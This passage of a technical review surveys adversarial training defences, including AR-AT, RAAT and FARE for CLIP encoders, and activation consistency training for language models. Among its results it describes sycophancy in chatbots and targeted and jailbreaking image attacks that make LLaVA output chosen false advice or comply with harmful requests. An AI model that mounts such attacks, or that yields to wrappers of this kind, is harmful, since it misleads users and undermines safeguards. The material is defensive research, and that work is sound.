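The penalty is zero in every row, but in the last row the network also misclassifies the clean image. A stop-gradient on the clean features prevents the penalty from directly changing them.

It doesn't hold those features still, however, because the same weights produce both sets of features and every update moves both. A single linear layer shows what happens. Let z = Wᵀx and z′ = Wᵀ(x + δ), so the attack displaces the feature by r = Wᵀδ. One gradient step of size η on the squared distance changes the clean feature as follows:

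| Part of the penalty | Change in the clean feature z |
|---|---|
| Purification | −η (x·x + x·δ) r |
| Corruption | +η (x·x) r |
| Both together | −η (x·δ) r |

The perturbation δ is small, so x·x is much larger than x·δ. The displacement r lowers the margin, as the attack intends. The corruption part therefore moves the clean feature in a harmful direction, the purification part moves it in the opposite, helpful direction, and the two nearly cancel. A deep network is more complicated, but this fits the measurements, in which the full penalty was almost unrelated to classification while each half was strongly related to it. It also suggests that the stop-gradient both protects the clean features and turns the penalty into an extra push towards correct classification.

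Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) had already compared symmetric and one-sided matching in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, under the names "bidirectional" and "pivot" loss, and found little difference. On MNIST, accuracy under an iterative attack was 88.5% with the bidirectional loss, 88.9% with the pivot loss and 60.2% with neither. On CIFAR-10, a heavier pivot loss lowered clean accuracy and eventually made training diverge. They attributed this to shrinking features, which made the classes overlap, so a one-sided loss can also degrade features if its weight is too high. Their defence relied mainly on one-step attacks during training and was weak overall. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) measured its accuracy at 16% with a perturbation budget of 0.015, compared with over 70% for standard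 adversarial training.

### The predictor head and separate normalisation

Waseda and colleagues' full method, asymmetric representation-regularised adversarial training (AR-AT), combines the stop-gradient with two other changes. One is a predictor head, a small two-layer network h that transforms the attacked feature before the comparison. Attacked features shift from epoch to epoch because the attack depends on the current weights and a random start. The predictor can adapt to some of this variation, so the classifier's weights need to adapt less. With the predictor, attacked features changed less between epochs and the gradients were smaller.

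The other change concerns batch normalisation. Xie and Yuille had blamed shared normalisation for the failure of mixed training on ImageNet. Waseda and colleagues found that clean and attacked features drifted apart during training, and that the stop-gradient made this worse by removing one of the two forces pulling them together. In AR-AT, clean images therefore pass through their own normalisation layers during training, while all other weights are shared:

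$$L_{\text{AR-AT}} = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p_{\text{aux}}(x),y\big) + \gamma\, D\big(h(z'),\,\mathrm{sg}(z_{\text{aux}})\big)$$

The subscript "aux" marks outputs computed with the clean images' layers. The weight α equals the clean accuracy in the previous epoch and β is 1 − α, so training puts more weight on attacked images as clean accuracy rises. The distance is an average over several layers in the last stage of the network.

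At test time, every image goes through the normalisation layers trained on attacked images, so there is no need to identify which images are attacked. Using the layers trained on clean images instead raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 92.8% but cut accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.1% to 2.0%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, questioned why separate normalisation helps. After standardising activations by their mean and spread, a batch normalisation layer also applies a learned scale and shift. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a mix of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, without feature matching, and separated these two steps independently:

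| Separate for clean and attacked images | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Mean and spread | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |
| Scale and shift | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| Both | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |

Either change recovers most of the robustness at this budget. At 16/255, however, a separate mean and spread gave only 10.6% under AutoAttack, while a separate scale and shift gave 23.4%, about as much as separating both. Clean and attacked images also had nearly the same averages when they passed through the same scale and shift. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of image are more like different tasks than different domains, and that each needs some parameters of its own.

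The first row of the table is also a severe case of gradient masking, which PGD-10 did not detect at all. A matching term can prevent this without separate layers. Adding a KL term between the clean and attacked outputs raised the fully shared network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.5% to 23.6% at the larger budget. The matching term may be why Waseda and colleagues' naive network, which also shared all its normalisation, still had 46.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

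### What each remedy contributes

Waseda and colleagues tested the stop-gradient and separate normalisation alone and together, without the predictor. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and network | Naive loss | Stop-gradient | Separate normalisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9 / 46.5 | 82.5 / 45.2 | 84.4 / 48.0 | 85.5 / 49.3 |
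| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.3 / 41.2 | 86.6 / 42.0 | 87.1 / 47.3 | 88.3 / 48.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.2 / 19.7 | 61.6 / 20.2 | 62.4 / 22.5 | 67.0 / 22.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 61.7 / 20.7 | 61.8 / 19.8 | 62.7 / 24.3 | 67.9 / 24.5 |

Most of the robustness comes from separate normalisation, which adds 1.5 to 6.1 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. The stop-gradient does little by itself, and it lowers robust accuracy in two of the four settings even though it largely removes the gradient conflict. When combined with separate normalisation, the stop-gradient adds 1.1 to 5.2 points of clean accuracy and changes robust accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Adding the predictor to both remedies on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy from 85.5% to 86.3% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.5% to 52.4%.

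So gradient similarity is a poor guide to the final result. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *ExGrad* that the angle between gradients doesn't show how an update affects the margins of attacked images. Their method measures this effect directly by trying a small step along each of three gradients, computed from clean images, attacked images, and attacked images with the model's weights slightly perturbed. It then chooses the combination predicted to improve the margins most, allowing negative coefficients. The clean gradient soon received a negative coefficient in nearly every batch. The model still improved on clean images because the other two gradients usually pointed partly in the clean gradient's direction.

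The benefits of subtracting the clean gradient depend on the attack used to measure them. On CIFAR-10 with a small WideResNet, training on perturbed weights alone gave 56.5% accuracy under PGD-20 and 51.1% under AutoAttack. The strongest subtraction raised PGD-20 accuracy to 59.2% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 50.0%. A milder setting raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and barely changed accuracy under either attack.

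### AR-AT against other defences

The full method gave these results on CIFAR-10, again as clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Defence | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8 / 42.4 | 86.1 / 46.3 |
| TRADES | 81.3 / 48.5 | 84.3 / 51.8 |
| MART | 82.2 / 47.8 | 86.1 / 49.1 |
| LBGAT | 85.0 / 48.9 | 88.2 / 52.6 |
| AR-AT | 87.8 / 49.0 | 90.9 / 50.8 |

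LBGAT trains a second network on clean images and trains the defended network to produce similar outputs. AR-AT has the highest clean accuracy in both columns, but its robust accuracy is level with LBGAT's on the smaller network and lower than both LBGAT's and TRADES's on the larger one. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, AR-AT reached 67.5% clean accuracy and 23.4% under AutoAttack, while MART reached 54.5% and 26.0%. Waseda and colleagues rank methods by the sum of the two accuracies, which favours AR-AT because a point of clean accuracy counts as much as a point of robustness. Averaging the weights over training raised AR-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack to 54.0% on the larger CIFAR-10 network, but the other methods in the table didn't use weight averaging.

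Training against a weaker attack can raise clean accuracy, so a fairer test is to compare AR-AT with methods trained that way. Waseda and colleagues trained TRADES with added weight perturbation at half the usual attack budget and got 89.4% clean accuracy and 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. AR-AT, trained at a slightly larger attack budget than usual, reached 89.8% and 52.6%. This suggests a real but modest improvement in the trade-off at high clean accuracy.

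AutoAttack is also a fairer test of AR-AT than of defences that add modules to the network, because AR-AT doesn't use its predictor or extra normalisation layers at test time. Training takes 15% longer than standard adversarial training, compared with 51% longer for TRADES. But the method depends on batch normalisation, which transformers generally lack.

Waseda and colleagues argue that LBGAT works for the same reasons as AR-AT, because its separate network for clean images blocks the corrupting gradient and has its own normalisation. To test this, they gave TRADES a stop-gradient, separate normalisation and a label loss on attacked images. Clean accuracy on the ResNet-18 rose from 81.3% to 85.6%, close to LBGAT's, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 48.5–48.6%. Without the separate normalisation, clean accuracy was only 80.9% but accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.9%, so the remedies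 have different effects at the output than at hidden layers.

Researchers disagree about whether clean features or predictions are good targets. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, note that some methods, including LBGAT, train a network's outputs on attacked images towards the predictions of a cleanly trained network, while others avoid those predictions as harmful.

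### Robust Alignment: features that move with the attack

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, doubt that clean and attacked features should match. They define "boundary samples" as training images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack can make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with weaker perturbations, or none, for only these images, robust accuracy hardly changed, and a small perturbation gave better clean accuracy than a full one. Weakening the attack on the remaining correctly classified images sharply reduced robustness. The two groups weren't matched in size, though, and there are probably fewer boundary samples, which could explain part of the difference.

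Their explanation is that full perturbations of boundary samples teach the network nothing general. The network bends its decision boundary around these images, so inputs that look alike can end up on different sides of it. They call this a misalignment between the input space and the latent space, the space of internal features. Their ideal is a network in which features change in proportion to the perturbation, at every layer ℓ:

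$$h_\ell(x+\mu\delta)-h_\ell(x)=\mu\,\big(h_\ell(x+\delta)-h_\ell(x)\big),\qquad 0\le\mu\le 1$$

In the four-channel example, half the perturbation should produce activations of (2.5, 1, 1, 0.75). Perfect feature matching is a special case: if the attack didn't change the features at all, both sides of the equation would be zero. A network whose features moved in a straight line to the wrong class would also satisfy the equation, so the classification loss is still necessary. One advantage of straight-line behaviour is that the margin has no local minima where a gradient attack could get stuck.

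The method they train, RAAT, only approximates this ideal. It makes two random variants of each image by cropping and flipping, attacks both, and blends the attacked variants pixel by pixel. The network's prediction for the blend should equal the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked variants:

$$L_{\text{RAAT}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(\tilde{x}),y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\Big(p\big(m\dot{x}'+(1-m)\ddot{x}'\big),\; m\,p(\dot{x})+(1-m)\,p(\ddot{x})\Big)$$

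The dots mark the two variants, m is a random number between 0 and 1, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL. The second term applies only to images that the network classifies correctly. The image x̃ carries a full perturbation if the network withstands the weak attack, and a tenth of one if it doesn't. Images that the network misclassifies also receive the smaller perturbation, which is surprising given MART's finding that leaving such images unperturbed reduces robustness.

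Hidden features don't appear in this loss, despite the definition that motivates it. When m equals 1, the second term penalises differences between the network's predictions on an attacked image and on its clean original, much like the matching terms in TRADES and adversarial logit pairing. Wang, Ye and colleagues prove that the term penalises curvature in the network's outputs but not slope, which fits their ideal. The proof assumes an attack budget close to zero, so it offers little evidence about attacks of ordinary size.

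Their ResNet-18 results, averaged over three runs, use the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-10 | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 47.62% | 55.39% | 24.51% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 53.20% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
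| RAAT | 83.69% | 54.55% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |

On CIFAR-10, RAAT's accuracy is 2.7 points higher than standard training's under PGD-10, but only 1.2 points higher under AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack accuracy is also 0.2 points higher than that of Cons-AT, an earlier method that matches the predictions for two attacked variants of the same image, but this difference is within the variation between runs. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger method that averages weights over training, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.1% to 82.8% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%.

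AR-AT and RAAT both treat the loss of clean accuracy as a side effect of how adversarial training handles features, and both hold that better training could reduce it. AR-AT attacks every image at full strength and pulls hidden features towards a fixed clean target. RAAT weakens some attacks and constrains only the outputs. Because it has no stop-gradient, its predictions on clean images can still drift towards those on attacked images.

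With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AR-AT has the higher absolute accuracy, at 87.8% on clean images and 49.0% under AutoAttack. But the two teams started from different baselines. Their versions of standard adversarial training have clean accuracies within a point of each other, but under AutoAttack the AR-AT team's reaches 42.4% and the other team's 46.7%. Against the stronger baseline, AR-AT's robustness gain would fall from 6.6 points to 2.3. Wang, Ye and colleagues didn't include AR-AT in their comparisons, so there is no direct test of which approach works better.

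## FARE: holding a CLIP image encoder to its original embeddings under attack

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images to produce similar embeddings (lists of numbers) for an image and a text about the same thing. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing the photograph's embedding with those of texts such as "a photo of a cat" and picking the text with the highest cosine similarity.

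Many vision-language models, which write captions or answer questions about images, rely solely on CLIP's image encoder to process those images. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, for example, each connect it to a different language model. An attack on the encoder can therefore affect all of these systems. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered images to fool OpenFlamingo and then showed them to LLaVA. LLaVA's score on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those people wrote for the same image and can exceed 100, fell from 115.5 to 25.5.

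### The FARE objective

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced an earlier defence, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2023. It treats CLIP as a classifier whose logits are the cosine similarities between an image's embedding and the text embeddings for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and fine-tunes the image encoder with standard adversarial training on the cross-entropy loss.

Schlarmann and colleagues saw two problems with this training. It protects only the similarities to ImageNet's class names, so embeddings can become badly distorted for other classes. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of an embedding, so training can change lengths arbitrarily, which matters because LLaVA and similar models use the embeddings without normalizing them.

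Their alternative, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses only images:

$$\min_\phi \sum_{i} \; \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Here φ is the encoder being trained and φ_org is a frozen copy of the original. For each image x, φ_org computes the clean embedding. PGD then searches for the permitted image z whose embedding under φ is furthest from that clean embedding, and training updates φ to reduce the squared distance between the two.

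FARE takes its training target from the image itself, so it doesn't need labels or the text encoder. Unlike the feature-matching methods for ordinary classifiers, it also doesn't need a classification loss. The original image embedding already lies close to the embeddings of suitable texts, and an encoder that reproduces it preserves that closeness.

The frozen target also prevents collapse, where a network lowers the distance by shrinking its features or making them all alike. If a FARE encoder gave every image the same embedding, its average squared distance to the targets would be at least the variance of the original embeddings, which is large. Shrinking the embeddings would also move them away from the targets. The stop-gradient in AR-AT protects less against collapse because its target still moves during training.

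The clean image is one of the permitted choices of z, so the loss is at least the squared distance between the new and original embeddings of the clean image. If the largest distance over all permitted z is r, the new embeddings of the clean and attacked images both lie within r of the original clean embedding, and therefore within 2r of each other. A small loss therefore keeps the new encoder close to the original on clean images and limits how far an attack can move its embeddings.

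### Why close embeddings preserve similarities to text

Classification with CLIP depends on cosine similarities, whereas FARE minimises a Euclidean distance. Theorem 3.1 in *Robust CLIP* connects them. For any image x and any text t with embedding ψ(t),

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right)\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

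The proof uses the fact that a cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1. The change in similarity is therefore the dot product of the scaled text vector with the difference between the two scaled image vectors, and its size can't exceed the length of that difference. That length is at most the sum of two terms, one from the distance between the unscaled image embeddings and one from the difference in their lengths. Each term is at most the distance between the embeddings divided by the length of one of them, which gives the factor of 2. Either embedding's length can be the divisor, so the smaller of the two bounds holds.

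The same argument works when the new encoder receives an attacked image z instead of x. If no similarity can change by more than B, an attack can't alter the prediction when the best class leads the runner-up by more than 2B.

This guarantee is weak in practice. If an embedding of length 10 moves by 1, the theorem allows its similarity to change by up to 0.2. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) reports that clean ImageNet images have an average similarity of only 0.285 to the text for their own label. The theorem gives a reason to minimise the distance, but measuring robustness still requires attacks.

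### The 2024 results

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, which LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use, for two epochs on ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They trained one version at a budget of 2/255 and another at 4/255, and trained TeCoA versions at the same budgets. The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on 13 datasets not used for training. They attacked the encoders with the two Auto-PGD components of AutoAttack.

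| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

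On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy is about seven points higher than TeCoA's at both training budgets. TeCoA is much better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. FARE also loses robustness faster when the attack exceeds its training budget. The version trained at 2/255 matches TeCoA at that budget but is 6.5 points behind at 4/255. With a smaller encoder trained at 1/255, the two methods likewise tied at 1/255, and FARE trailed by 6.7 points at 4/255.

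Almost all of FARE's half-point lead in the bottom right of the table comes from PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes. FARE scores 50.0% on PCAM without an attack and 50.2% under the strongest attack, and an encoder that always gave the same answer might score about the same. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%.

The advantage is clearer inside LLaVA, where Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder and retrained nothing else:

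| Encoder in LLaVA (training budget) | Captions (COCO), clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions (VQAv2), clean | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

On clean images, FARE's embeddings stayed closer to the originals than TeCoA's, which fits these results. The average squared distance was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. LLaVA's language model was trained on the original embeddings, so it works better with FARE's. LLaVA actually uses the encoder's second-last-layer outputs for every image patch, whereas FARE's loss covers only one summary vector at the end. In early tests, including all the outputs in the loss used more memory and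 brought no improvement.

These tests ran Auto-PGD against several reference captions or answers, then attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. At 4/255, with a FARE encoder in OpenFlamingo, an older single attack left a caption score of 55.6, while the new sequence reduced it to 21.7.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as false advice to sell stocks. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded on every image using 10,000 steps and a budget of 2/255. With either the FARE or the TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255, it never succeeded in 150 attempts, even at a budget of 4/255. Jailbreaking images, which are designed to make the model comply with harmful requests, were harder to stop. At 64/255, LLaVA complied with 36 of 40 harmful prompts with the original encoder and 23 with either FARE or TeCoA. Without an attack, it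 complied with 12 to 14, depending on the encoder.

### Putting text back into the objective

FARE's training attack moves the image embedding as far as possible in any direction, but an attacker who wants a wrong label only needs to move it away from the right text. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen compared FARE's attack with TeCoA's, which targets the label, on the original CLIP. FARE's attack lowered the average similarity to the original image from 1 to 0.271, and the similarity to the label's text from 0.285 to 0.170. TeCoA's attack lowered them to 0.597 and 0.120. FARE therefore trains on larger displacements than TeCoA does, but they do less damage to classification.

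QT-AFT keeps FARE's loss and adds a term that ties the attacked image to a caption of about 50 words. Another vision-language model writes the captions in advance. The training attack maximises both terms, so it moves the embedding away from both the original image and what the caption describes. Replacing the captions with class labels, which amounts to combining FARE with TeCoA, gave less than half the gain in average robustness.

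Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, questioned whether a single text is a good target. They attacked images of six animal classes by lowering their similarity to "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Every attack lowered that similarity, but only 64.8% lowered the similarity to richer descriptions of the same class. When they compared the descriptions with separate patches of the image, the share fell to 28.6%. Their method, SAFT, therefore uses the average similarity to five descriptions per class, both to attack images and to fine-tune CLIP. A language model writes the descriptions, and a filter removes those that stray too far from the class name.

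Each cell below gives average clean accuracy, then average robust accuracy, on datasets outside the training set:

| Encoder and attack | TeCoA | FARE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, AutoAttack at 4/255 | 43.3 / 21.8 | 50.3 / 22.4 | QT-AFT: 51.6 / 25.8 |
| ViT-L/14, AutoAttack at 4/255 | 46.2 / 25.0 | 54.5 / 25.5 | QT-AFT: 57.2 / 24.7 |
| ViT-B/32, PGD-100 at 1/255 | 43.1 / 26.0 | 58.7 / 17.9 | SAFT: 55.3 / 35.4 |
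| ViT-L/14, PGD-100 at 1/255 | not reported | 61.9 / 43.5 | SAFT: 63.1 / 53.5 |

PCAM also distorts the comparison on the larger encoder, making QT-AFT appear to lose its robustness advantage over FARE. FARE scores 48.0% on PCAM with and without the attack, while QT-AFT falls from 60.7% to 28.4%. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads by 24.3% to 23.5%. On the smaller encoder, leaving out PCAM puts TeCoA ahead of FARE, by 21.8% to 20.7%. Training with labels thus seems to reduce clean accuracy on new datasets without lowering robustness much.

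The ViT-L/14 tests of QT-AFT used the encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues had released. FARE scored 33.2% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 33.3% in the original paper. Clean accuracy was six points lower in the newer test, so the evaluations weren't identical. Still, FARE's robust accuracy showed no sign of collapsing as adversarial logit pairing's did.

In the SAFT comparison, FARE has the highest clean accuracy on the small encoder but is eight points less robust than TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues found the two methods about equally robust, at 38.0% and 38.2%, with the same architecture and budget. They trained on ImageNet with ten attack steps, whereas Zhang, Huang and colleagues used the smaller Tiny ImageNet and two steps. Two steps may be too few for FARE, whose attack has to search in every direction.

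SAFT's lead also depends on the attack used. Its average gain over TGA-ZSR, whose loss it builds on, is 3.9 points under PGD-100 but 1.2 under AutoAttack. Its ten-point lead over FARE on the large encoder is doubtful, because SAFT's listed robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy to two decimal places on three of the 15 datasets, and the individual figures average 55.7% instead of the stated 53.5%.

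Another way to combine the approaches is to train one encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's, and continuously average their weights into a third, as Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) do in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*. If the two were trained independently, they would diverge, and averaging their weights would work badly, so each also learns to match the other on clean images. Nguyen and colleagues report that the merged encoder outperforms encoders trained with either loss alone.

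### Whether the frozen target limits robustness

The frozen target lets users swap a FARE encoder into LLaVA without retraining LLaVA, but it also forces the new encoder to reproduce the embeddings of a network that was never robust. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this limits FARE. They retrained FARE at a higher image resolution and compared it in LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder of the same size trained adversarially from the start on image-text pairs from across the web. They had to retrain LLaVA to use AdvXLCLIP-L's embeddings.

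| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE (4/255) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

*Average CIDEr on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets, under the strongest attack.*

Targeted attacks failed against FARE at 4/255 but largely succeeded at 8/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports average gains over FARE at 8/255 of only 1.8 points on captioning and 1.4 percentage points on question answering.

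The large gap in the table doesn't show that the frozen target is the cause, because AdvXLCLIP-L also had far more adversarial training data and LLaVA was adapted to that encoder. A fairer test would train with FARE's loss on the same data, or retrain LLaVA around an encoder fine-tuned without the constraint. For someone who can't retrain the language model, keeping the encoder close to its original embeddings is still the practical choice.

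FARE also leaves the text encoder as it was. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP needs a robust text encoder as well.

### Moving towards a target without recovering it

An attacker can also push an image's embedding towards a chosen text, for example moving the embedding of a dog photograph closer to that of "a photo of a truck". The resulting rise in similarity is measured with the same encoder that the attack optimises against, yet papers often cite it as evidence that the attack put the target concept into the image. Yang and Zhou (2026) tested whether an independent network would also detect the target there in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*.

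They attacked six encoders, including the original CLIP, FARE and TeCoA, at budgets of 4/255, 16/255 and 64/255. The judge was a ResNet-50 that had learned ImageNet's classes from labels and played no part in the attack. For a target class a, they measured

$$S_a = D_a - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{a'} D_{a'}$$

where D_a is the amount by which the attack raises the judge's logit for a relative to its other logits. The sum runs over 16 randomly chosen other classes, so a change that merely confuses the judge doesn't count as evidence for the target. As a reference, they blended each image half and half with a real picture of the target, which gave a score of 5.37.

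| Attacked encoder | Evidence, 4/255 | Evidence, 16/255 | Evidence, 64/255 | Similarity to target text, 64/255 | Target in judge's top five, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.488 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 0.31 | 2.44 | 3.40 | 0.384 | 19.0% |
| TeCoA | 0.29 | 3.16 | 5.24 | 0.322 | 29.3% |

Images reach the highest similarity to the target with the original CLIP, but a separate judge network detects almost no evidence of the target in them. The original CLIP's embedding moves easily in response to patterns that the judge does not associate with the target. The embeddings of FARE and TeCoA are harder to move, and the image changes that do move them produce more evidence of the target in the judge. Within each robust encoder, images whose similarity rose more also tended to show more evidence, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.51, while the correlation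 for the original CLIP was about zero.

Still, no encoder's average reached the reference level, even at the very large budget of 64/255. TeCoA came within 3% of it, and a repeat calibration put the reference at 4.65, below TeCoA's score, so Yang and Zhou treat TeCoA's result as undecided. FARE scored below both reference values. On a separate set of images at 64/255, a stronger optimiser (100 steps of PGD) raised FARE's similarity to the target from 0.383 to 0.542 but lowered the evidence from 3.38 to 2.99.

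These figures can't be used to rank FARE and TeCoA as defences, because the encoders were existing checkpoints trained with different perturbation budgets. TeCoA's was 1/255 and FARE's was apparently 4/255, though Yang and Zhou couldn't confirm FARE's. An attack can also do harm even when the independent evidence is weak. LLaVA takes the encoder's embedding directly as input, and with the original CLIP it repeated the attacker's sentence every time at 2/255.

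The recognisable patterns in attacks on robust encoders may also help attackers. *VEAttack* (2025) found that images altered to fool FARE lowered the average performance of vision-language models with the original CLIP encoder by 58.5%. Images altered to fool CLIP had little effect on models with robust encoders. Although a published FARE encoder protects the systems that adopt it, attackers can also use it to craft images against systems that still use the original CLIP encoder.

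## Activation consistency training: the same idea in language models

A chatbot may answer a plain question correctly but get it wrong when the user adds "I think the answer is B", a failure called sycophancy. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the user puts the same request inside a role-playing story, which is called a jailbreak. In both cases, text added to the clean prompt, called a wrapper, changes the model's response. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed activation consistency training (ACT), which trains a model to process the wrapped prompt with nearly the same internal activations as the clean one. They compared it with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method by James Chua and colleagues that matches the model's answers to the two prompts rather than its activations.

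### Activation patching

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Before any training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether restoring the clean activations would stop sycophancy. They ran clean multiple-choice questions through Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and recorded the residual stream at every layer and token. They then ran the same questions with a misleading hint and replaced the activations with the recorded ones, a technique called activation patching. They padded the start of the prompts to make their lengths equal, and stopped patching once the model began its answer.

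Without patching, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time. Patching every layer raised this to 86%, while patching only layer 20 raised it to 65%. Irpan and colleagues attributed the remaining 14% to ordinary factual errors or to the model picking up the hint while writing its answer. Full patching imitates a model that has learned to reproduce the clean activations exactly, so it roughly shows how much matching them could achieve. It is impractical as a defence because it needs the clean version of every prompt, and nobody can reliably remove the wrapper from an arbitrary prompt.

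### The loss and the matching suffix

ACT trains the model to produce the patched activations by itself:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\big\|h_{\theta,\ell,t}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-\mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},\ell,t}(p_{\text{clean}})\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here h is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, N is the number of layers, and T is the set of tokens that the loss covers. The target comes from the clean prompt and the model's initial weights, θ_init, and stays fixed throughout training, like FARE's frozen target. FARE's loss also limits how far the clean embeddings can move, whereas ACT's constrains only the activations on wrapped prompts. ACT's loss therefore doesn't directly preserve the model's behaviour on clean prompts, so this behaviour has to be measured.

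The set T is the longest run of tokens that the two prompts share at the end. If the clean prompt is a question with its answer options, and the wrapper "I like answer A, but what do you think?" comes before it, T covers the whole question and its options. T excludes the wrapper's tokens, which have no counterpart in the clean prompt. Any shared tokens before the wrapper would add nothing to the loss at first, because each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so their activations are the same in both prompts. The tokens after the wrapper are the same words in a different context, so the loss on them can teach the model to ignore that difference.

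Irpan and colleagues chose to match only the shared suffix after early attempts to match all token positions led to divergent behaviour. This restriction weakens ACT against jailbreaks that add text at the end of a prompt. In the extreme case, the shared suffix is only the marker that ends the prompt.

### Matching activations or matching answers

BCT first records the model's answer y to the clean prompt, then trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt:

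$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid p_{\text{wrapped}})$$

The symbol π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. BCT computes its loss only on the answer, while ACT computes its loss only on the prompt. Neither method needs a person to write the correct response.

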